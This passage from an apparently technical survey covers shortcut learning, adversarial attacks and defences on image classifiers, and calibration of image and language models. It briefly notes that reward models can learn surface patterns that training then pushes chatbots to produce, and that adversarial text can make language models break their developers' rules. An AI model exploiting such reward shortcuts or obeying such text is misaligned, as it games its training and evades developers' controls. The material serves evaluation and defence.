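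Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the fault lay mostly in the last layer, which gives the background too much weight. They freeze all the other layers, run a small set of held-out pictures through them, and refit the last layer on the outputs. The held-out set must contain equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the label. The method takes minutes on one graphics processor and matched or beat the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

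Refitting only the last layer fails if the real features never reach it. In one experiment, each picture combined a simple handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the class in training, the network learned much less about the vehicles. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and that refitting on features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

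| Method | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Reweighting, group DRO | The group of every training picture |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The environment of every training picture |
| Training twice | The groups of a small validation set |
| Last-layer retraining | The groups of a small, balanced held-out set |

Newer methods try to do without group labels. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for features shared by pictures that the network puts in the same class even though they belong to different ones. It then refits the last layer so that those features no longer lead to the right answer.

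### How the methods compare with plain training

Two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, soon published a more sceptical study, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It examined methods that train on several sources of data in order to do well on a source they have never seen, running nine algorithms on seven collections under the same conditions. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best published results on all seven. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also objected that many methods came without a rule for choosing their settings. They regard such methods as incomplete, because a developer can't tune a method on data from a hospital or country that is not yet available.

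Their finding is consistent with the results on Waterbirds. In that work, the researchers knew the misleading cue, and the test set contained the same four groups as the training data, whereas domain generalisation requires good performance after an unspecified change.

Penalties on the size of the weights are another common remedy. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed five of them in a linear model. Suppose a bird's shape and its background always agree in training, and the correct rule gives a weight of 1 to the shape and 0 to the background. The L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, is the same for this rule as for one that gives 0 to the shape and 1 to the background, so training may settle on the background alone. The L2 penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, is lowest when the two weights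 are equal, so it takes weight from the shape as well as the background. Hong and colleagues proved that L2 and two variants of it shrink the shortcut's weight, but they can also suppress the features that matter. In their experiments, some models still relied on misleading information after regularisation.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested several remedies under conditions closer to medicine, with little data and a very strong misleading cue. They also kept the cue in the validation set, whereas earlier studies, such as that of Sagawa and colleagues, had often balanced theirs. If Sagawa and colleagues had kept the training data's mix, their validation set would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, and one more mistake would have changed accuracy on that group by seven points. Delzer and Bender found that having so few examples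 makes choosing settings, or even choosing between models, unreliable.

Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited pictures to the training data to break the link between cue and label. There is reason for some caution about the ranking, because Bender helped to develop that method and the study applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the cue, although developers normally use it from the start. For the methods that needed group labels, Delzer and Bender also tried to produce the labels automatically by clustering heat maps, but this worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

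Training on less data can also make a classifier less robust. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

When the cue is known, last-layer retraining is the easiest remedy. Suppose the household-object app detects soap partly by the presence of a sink. Its developers label 400 photographs that they kept out of training, 100 for each combination of soap or no soap with sink or no sink. They refit the last layer on half of them and test it on the other half. Suppose accuracy on soap without a sink rises from 52% to 80%. The new figure has a margin of error of 11 points either way because it is based on only 50 photographs. The gain is real, but the developers need more photographs to say how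 large it is. The problem remains unsolved for cues that nobody has identified.

### Why networks learn the simpler cue first

Training twice assumes that a network learns the misleading cue faster than the real one, and last-layer retraining assumes that the network eventually learns both. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) examines these assumptions mathematically in a two-layer network.

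Each input in the model is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the misleading cue, which equals the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label alone. When the first is +1, the label is +1 half the time, so the network has to combine the two. The third number is useful by itself. If it matches the label 95% of the time, putting weight on it lowers the loss at once, and LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that its influence grows exponentially fast. The network soon classifies most examples confidently and correctly. Those examples then contribute almost no gradient, so little pushes the network towards the XOR rule.

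As the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn XOR if the third number were absent. The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as the lists grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions is fixed, the network eventually learns XOR as well, in a separate set of units, without forgetting the cue. The share in Waterbirds is fixed at 5%, and the results on grey backgrounds fit this finding.

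The size of the training batches may matter too. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) analysed a network that already contains one part for the shortcut and another for the real feature. In their analysis, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the real feature. On coloured digits, their networks learned the colour quickly and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar also covers training in batches, but only large ones, which may explain part of the difference.

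### Text classifiers and reward models

Text datasets contain shortcuts of the same kind. For the MultiNLI dataset, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "no" and "never", so a classifier can do well by looking for those words. Similarly, filters for toxic comments flag harmless comments that mention certain religions or ethnic groups, because toxic comments in their training data mention those groups more often than harmless ones do.

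*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such cues. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests select the patterns associated with a particular label, and a second sample has to confirm them. Another program rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern. The code for each pattern also sorts texts into groups for last-layer retraining, so nobody has to assign the groups by hand.

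On MultiNLI, the test confirmed that BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, and its successor RoBERTa on six. Retraining improved accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat such shortcuts. On a collection of online comments, accuracy on the worst group was 70.1%, whether the groups were formed automatically or labelled by hand. On film reviews, the method found no pattern that the classifiers relied on, and retraining against the candidates did not help.

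Reward models could pick up similar shortcuts. A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. If the preferred answers share a surface pattern unrelated to quality, the reward model can learn to score answers by that pattern, and training then pushes the chatbot to produce it. Ravuru and Srivastava found misleading patterns in RewardBench 2, a collection of such preference data. They ran only the search and the statistical tests on it, and did not test whether any reward model relies on the patterns.

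## Testing against images changed on purpose to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. Because the attacker calculates the change for one picture and one network, it can do far more harm than noise or blur, which are applied without regard to the network, while altering the picture far less.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. They kept the network's weights fixed and used gradients to adjust the pixels, much as training uses gradients to adjust the weights. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet (2012) labelled altered photographs "ostrich", although the average change was about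 0.65% of the brightness range.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes calculated to cause them. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a neural network still labeled half of them correctly. Calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Altered pictures could also fool networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on different examples. Among six networks that classified digits, pictures made to fool one caused errors in another between 2% and 87% of the time. An attacker without a copy of a company's network can therefore sometimes fool it using pictures made to fool a similar network they built.

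### Why tiny changes add up

At first, researchers suspected that deep networks were too erratic. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they were too simple. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises those with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

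change in score = ε × average size of the weights × number of pixel values

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

| Picture | Pixel values | Change in score, signs chosen by an attacker | Typical change, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
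| 224 by 224 colour picture | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 |

The attacker can push the large picture's score from 3, a 95% probability of "soap", down to −2.9, a 5% probability. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they barely move the score. The example assumes that classifiers for large pictures have weights as big as those for small ones. If the weights shrink as the picture grows, the effect is weaker.

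Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks behave nearly linearly over short distances, and used this idea to build a fast attack. It calculates the slope of the loss for each pixel value and moves every value by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

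This explanation is wrong if it is taken to mean that a network is exactly linear between a picture and its altered version. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two pictures usually lie on different pieces. The path between them also crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. But a score can still climb steadily across many pieces, so the adding up of small changes to many pixels is still a good explanation of why the changes can be so small.

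### Which changes the attacker may make

A claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make to an image and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Without limits on the changes, the attacker could replace the image with a different one, so no classifier can be defended against every change. The most common limit for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker has the network's weights in a "white-box" attack but not in a "black-box" attack.

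Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give an example of why tests need a sensible limit on how much each pixel value can change. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy when each value could move by 0.7 of the full range. An attacker who can move values by more than half the range can turn every picture into the same grey square, so the reported accuracy only showed that the attack was weak.

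Robustness to one kind of change also carries over poorly to others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results for an ImageNet network trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. It was 57.7% accurate against such changes, 47.0% when the limit applied instead to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and 22.2% when it applied to the sum of the sizes of the changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily.

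### Defences that hid the slopes

Many early defences looked strong because they stopped the attack from working properly. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of ten levels before classifying the picture. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attack that relies on slopes can't work out how to change the picture, even though pictures that fool the classifier still exist.

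Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, whose designers all claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied in some way on hiding gradients. Where a defence cleaned up the image first, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence but calculated the gradients as though the cleaning step left the image unchanged. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradients over many random draws. Keeping to the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen, they broke one of the seven partly and the other six completely, reducing the accuracy of those six under attack to below 10%.

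Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. A defence therefore deserves little trust if only its designers have tested it.

### Adversarial training

One of the two defences that did not rely on hidden slopes was adversarial training, as developed by Mądry and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47% on CIFAR-10, in line with what its designers had reported. The method chooses the weights that minimise

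average over the training pictures of (the largest loss that any allowed change can cause)

Suppose network A has a loss of 0.05 on a picture and 6.0 after the worst allowed change, while network B has losses of 0.20 and 0.90. A is better under the ordinary training objective, but B is better under adversarial training, which minimizes the loss after the worst change. Adversarial training resembles group DRO, except that it uses the worst change to a picture instead of the worst group of pictures.

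Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly, so the method searches for it. For each picture, it starts from a random allowed change, takes seven small steps that raise the loss, and moves any pixel value past the limit back to it. It then trains the network on the altered picture. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for individual pictures and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which suggests that the search rarely misses a much worse change. Training against a one-step attack failed because networks learned to resist only that attack.

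The robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network, meaning its accuracy under attack, depended heavily on what the attacker had.

| Where the attacker calculated the changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| On a copy of the network with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| On an independent copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| On the network itself, in one step | 56.1% |
| On the network itself, in 20 steps | 45.8% |

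With ordinary training, the same design was 95.2% accurate on unaltered pictures, about eight points higher than when it was trained for robustness. Training for robustness also required much larger networks, and small networks trained this way sometimes gave every picture the same label.

Adversarially trained models still tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. About half the pairs matched only approximately in design, but all the ImageNet pairs matched exactly.

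### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change can alter the answer for a given picture, so a stronger attack can't break it later. One approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. If the top class leads by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 8 points per unit of change, no change smaller than 0.25 units can overturn the answer. Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes a vote, and a larger majority guarantees resistance to a larger change. Certified defences greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. A network from 2020 with a guaranteed accuracy of 32.2% on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255 per value, classifies only 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a newer design with 71.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 65.0% under attack, but against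 a much smaller change. The 65.0% was measured by running attacks, so it is an upper limit on the guaranteed accuracy.

### Robust accuracy by 2026

The usual scoreboard is RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It restricts which defences can enter because some, such as those that use randomness, often make attacks harder to run without adding much robustness. The best CIFAR-10 result on its list in April 2026 came from a 2024 network trained with 300 million extra synthetic pictures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a slightly higher figure. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion web pictures and beat the previous record by 11 points.

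| Benchmark and limit per value | Model | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017, retested | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench leader, from 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
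| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Accuracy figures measured under attack are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. The second-place model on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to it. The figure from Wu and colleagues comes from AutoAttack alone.

The problem is much smaller on these benchmarks but not solved. An attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 models misclassify about a quarter of the images with changes that don't mislead people. Progress has slowed, at least on the public list, where Bunzel found no model newer than 2024. Attackers can also still find adversarial text that makes language models break their developers' rules.

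### Patterns that people do not see

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the class, and that networks use them because training rewards any cue that predicts the label. On this view, adversarial examples are not just flaws in the networks. An attacker changes those patterns and leaves alone the shapes that people look at.

To test whether networks can learn from patterns too faint for people to notice, researchers altered pictures so that a network gave them a wrong label, then gave the pictures that label. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as dogs marked "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance. It could only have learned to do so from the faint patterns.

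According to this argument, the same altered picture can fool several networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. The argument also explains the drawback of adversarial training, which makes a network give up cues that are useful but easy to change.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks see much as people do. It used 1,008 generated pictures, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes. Each network agreed with people 48.6–51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network.

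That result is less bad than it sounds, because two networks that give opposite answers to a two-way question must average 50% agreement with people. The fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore share some of people's judgements but still rely on cues that people don't use.

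### Whether attackers need tiny changes

Critics object that the standard threat model, in which an attacker makes changes too small to notice, fits few real attackers. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or add a border, and doesn't care whether the change is visible. Someone avoiding a face recognition camera can wear a mask. In 2016 researchers fooled a face recognition system with specially printed spectacle frames that anyone could see.

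I find the objection convincing as a point about security priorities. A high score against changes of 8/255 is weak evidence that a classifier will resist stickers or spectacles. A low score is still informative where an attacker can edit the image file, because an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. Tiny changes also matter when a person will see the picture and might notice larger ones, as with an altered scan submitted with an insurance claim.

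### Running the check

The evaluator first writes down who would gain from a wrong answer, what they could change, and whether they could get a copy of the network. For the app that names household objects for blind people, few attackers could edit a photograph between the camera and the classifier. But a manufacturer could print a pattern on its packaging that makes the app name its brand. The evaluator should test printed patterns under different lighting and from different angles, since the 8/255 benchmark would provide little information about their effect.

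If attackers can edit the image files, the evaluator runs a many-step attack that uses the network's weights and starts from several random points, then repeats it with higher limits on how much each pixel may change. An undefended classifier's accuracy should fall as the limit rises, for example from 90% to 55%, 21% and 3%. If a defended version still scores 78% at a limit of 128/255, the attack is failing, because that limit lets it turn every picture plain grey. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or a black-box attack that beats a white-box one.

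The last decision is whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered pictures. Compared with an ordinarily trained network, Mądry and colleagues' network was 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures and about 45.8 points more accurate on attacked ones, assuming ordinary training leaves accuracy near zero under attack. It makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than 7.9 ÷ (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%, of the pictures. Ordinary training is better for an app with almost no attackers, unless a single successful attack would do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

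## Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy

If a model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a clinic that asks a doctor to check only the scans below 90% confidence will miss many errors.

### Expected calibration error

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of right answers equals the confidence. Nobody can test this exactly, since a confidence such as 0.8137 may occur only once in a test set. Guo and colleagues used an approximation from 2015 called the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

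ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two bins.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |
| 400 | 70% | 65% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%. If the confidence in the first bin were justified, about 30 of its 600 predictions would be wrong, but 120 are. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an accuracy of 75% in the second bin would also give 11%. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, shows the direction because overconfident bins lie below the diagonal and underconfident ones above it.

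A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The classifier in the table is right 74% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 74%, its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could pick out the doubtful cases. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that badly calibrated scores can still rank every right answer above every wrong one. An evaluator who plans to send doubtful cases to people should therefore also count the errors above the chosen threshold.

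### Why more accurate networks became overconfident

Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues tested whether this still held by comparing LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

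Guo and colleagues then varied one feature of a network at a time. Adding layers, or more filters in each layer, reduced classification errors but substantially raised the expected calibration error. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, improved calibration even well past the point of best accuracy. Developers had been reducing weight decay, and the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that these features cause overconfidence.

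Their explanation starts with the training loss. Even after a network classifies every training picture correctly, the loss keeps falling as long as the network's confidence rises. For example, if a training picture has scores of 4, 2 and 0 and belongs to the first class, doubling the scores raises the top probability from 0.87 to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02. If a new picture gets the same scores but belongs to the second class, doubling them raises its loss from 2.14 to 4.02. Accuracy stays the same because the prediction is wrong either way.

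Guo and colleagues saw a ResNet's probabilities become less reliable as its accuracy improved late in training on CIFAR-100. Its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its loss on the same images rose.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

probability of class k = exp(score of k ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all classes

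Dividing scores of 4, 2 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and lowers the top probability from 0.87 to about 0.67. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a very high one spreads the probability evenly over the classes, and one near zero pushes the top probability towards 1. Accuracy can't change, because the largest score is still the largest after the division. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the scores guarantees this.

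Developers fit the temperature on labelled pictures kept out of training, choosing the value that gives the lowest average loss while the network's weights stay fixed. Suppose a two-class network gives scores of 4 and 0 to each of 100 validation pictures, which means 98% confidence, but gets 88 right.

| Temperature | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.37 |
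| 4 | 73% | 0.43 |

The best temperature is about 2, where confidence matches accuracy. Real networks give different scores to different pictures, so one temperature can't make confidence match accuracy in every bin, but the search for the best temperature is just as simple. Guo and colleagues' search took about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

| Network and test | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
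| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |

More elaborate corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, for example, fits a weight for every pair of classes, which comes to 10,000 weights for CIFAR-100. It overfitted the validation images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling can also fail when the validation set is small. If the network happens to classify every validation picture correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted network ends up with 100% confidence in every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

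### What one temperature cannot correct

Fitting the temperature assumes that the validation pictures resemble the pictures in use. Suppose the two-class network is used in a new place, where it gets only 60% right but its scores still differ by 4. At the fitted temperature its confidence stays at 88%, which is 28 points too high. The right temperature would be about 10, but the developers can't know that without labels from the new place.

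*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that accuracy and calibration both decline as images move further from the training data. Methods that improved calibration on ordinary data did not necessarily improve it on shifted data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same limit for models that classify satellite images and other Earth observations. A temperature fitted on clean images did not correct for artificial corruptions, and averaging the predictions of several networks helped only partly.

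Even without a shift, a model that is well calibrated overall may be poorly calibrated for a particular group, because Guo and colleagues define calibration over all the data. The household-object app, for example, recognised 90% of the soap photographs overall but only 52% of those without a sink. If it gave every soap photograph a confidence of 90%, its ECE on them would be zero, but its confidence would be 38 points too high for those without a sink. Raising the temperature enough to correct those few photographs would make the app badly underconfident on all the others. The evaluator has to calculate calibration separately for each group, as with error rates.

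### How the bins distort the estimate

The ECE is an estimate, and Minderer and colleagues describe two errors that push it in opposite directions. One comes from wide bins, which can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions with 82% confidence and 92% accuracy, and 100 more with 98% confidence and 88% accuracy. The bin's average confidence and average accuracy are both 90%, so it shows no gap, although each group is off by ten points.

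Narrow bins can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, because they hold few predictions and chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated bin with 80% confidence shows an average gap of about ten points if it holds ten predictions, and about one point if it holds 1,000. These chance gaps are smaller for accurate models, so the number of bins can change which model looks better calibrated. In one group of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate networks had a higher or a lower ECE depending on the number of bins.

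An evaluator should compare only calibration figures calculated with the same bins, and should repeat the calculation with a different number of bins. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), needs no bins. It also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

### Whether newer image models are better calibrated

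Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 models from 16 families and found no such general trend. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, two recent kinds of network that cut a picture into patches and use no convolutions, were among the best calibrated. They were also highly accurate, and their calibration declined more slowly on corrupted pictures.

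Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. The amount of training data didn't explain the differences between families. One ResNet had an expected calibration error of 1.85% after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that network design mattered but didn't prove it.

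They also found that the network families that were best calibrated on ordinary pictures generally stayed well calibrated on shifted ones. Both this result and that of Ovadia and colleagues can be right, because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of repairing calibration, not network designs. A developer can gain more by choosing a well-calibrated design than by repairing a poorly calibrated model.

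Accuracy usually matters more than small differences in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks in a setting where the user can reject doubtful predictions for a fixed penalty. One network's error rate was eight percentage points lower, and the other's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty from errors and rejections at every rejection rate up to 70%.

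In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that the newest image models they tested tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%. An older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the older model. The study covered only six networks on ImageNet, and they differed in both design and training, so it can't show which of the two causes underconfidence.

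Underconfidence can help a model's calibration under a shift. Pictures from a new source usually lower accuracy more than confidence, so the gap between the two shrinks if confidence started too low. On the recollected ImageNet test, the ECE of the three newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the three older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Correcting the underconfidence first removes this benefit. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 3.4 points on the most heavily corrupted pictures. But on medical pictures, even the newer models became worse calibrated as corruption increased their errors.

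Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on real shifts, reported in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as new scanners, new locations and new staining methods for tissue samples. Classifiers that started from a large pretrained model such as CLIP were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted data.

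They also found a simple way to improve temperature scaling. Adding pictures unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures, to the calibration set improved calibration under shift, even for medical classifiers. About one texture for every ten ordinary pictures worked well. This often made calibration worse on ordinary data, so a developer has to decide which matters more. Averaging three models also helped, but in that case it was better to fit a temperature to each model before averaging and leave the textures out.

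After temperature scaling, miscalibration is nearly solved for images like those in the calibration set. On images from a different distribution, it is smaller than in 2017 but still present.

### Image-text models

CLIP's similarity scores between a picture and the phrase for each class lie close together, so CLIP divides them by a temperature of 0.01, learned in training, before converting them to probabilities. For two classes with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, this gives the first a probability of 99%, compared with 51% without the division. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the raw scores give nearly equal probabilities to every class, so a developer who leaves out the learned temperature will find CLIP severely underconfident.

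CLIP is fairly well calibrated when used without task-specific training. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average ECE of 4.3% on eleven datasets. Calibration worsens when developers adapt CLIP to each new picture without labels, a technique called test-time adaptation. One method, test-time prompt tuning, makes altered copies of the picture and keeps those with the most concentrated predictions. It then adjusts the text prompts to make the average prediction more concentrated, which raises confidence whether or not the answer is right. With this method, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.2%, and the ECE rose to 11.3%.

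Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, found the same with five adaptation methods on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The last two columns show results with a temperature fitted in the usual way and with their own remedy, which raises the temperature for each picture until the probabilities are as spread out as CLIP's original ones.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, usual temperature | ECE, matched to original CLIP |
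|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not adapted | 57.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| TPT (prompt tuning) | 59.8% | 12.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| TPS | 63.2% | 28.5% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| TDA | 58.5% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| DPE | 63.9% | 22.4% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| DLAE | 64.1% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 6.7% |

On one of the four collections, Jiang and colleagues looked only at the pictures whose predicted class did not change after adaptation, which were between 61% and 90% of the total for four of the methods. Accuracy on these pictures therefore stayed the same, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 points.

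Their remedy needs no labels and keeps the gain in accuracy, but it relies on CLIP's original confidence being about right. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, CLIP was underconfident. Adapting it with DPE corrected this, but the remedy undid the correction and raised the ECE from 1.7% to 5.4%. Liang and colleagues also use CLIP's original confidence as the target, and their method cut the ECE of prompt tuning from 11.3% to 4.3% with the same accuracy.

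### Language models after instruction and preference training

A language model is also a classifier, because it gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, its confidence is the probability it gives to the letter it chooses. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Mattei and Loureiro, citing a 2025 study, say that models are reasonably well calibrated after the first stage and that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make their calibration worse.

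*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 before and after preference training by asking the same questions in different words. The original model was well calibrated on individual wordings, while the chat version's answers varied more with the phrasing.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions after fitting a temperature on either general instructions and answers or questions like those in the test.

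| Model | ECE, no correction | Temperature from general data | Temperature from matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 17.8% | 25.1% | 2.2% |
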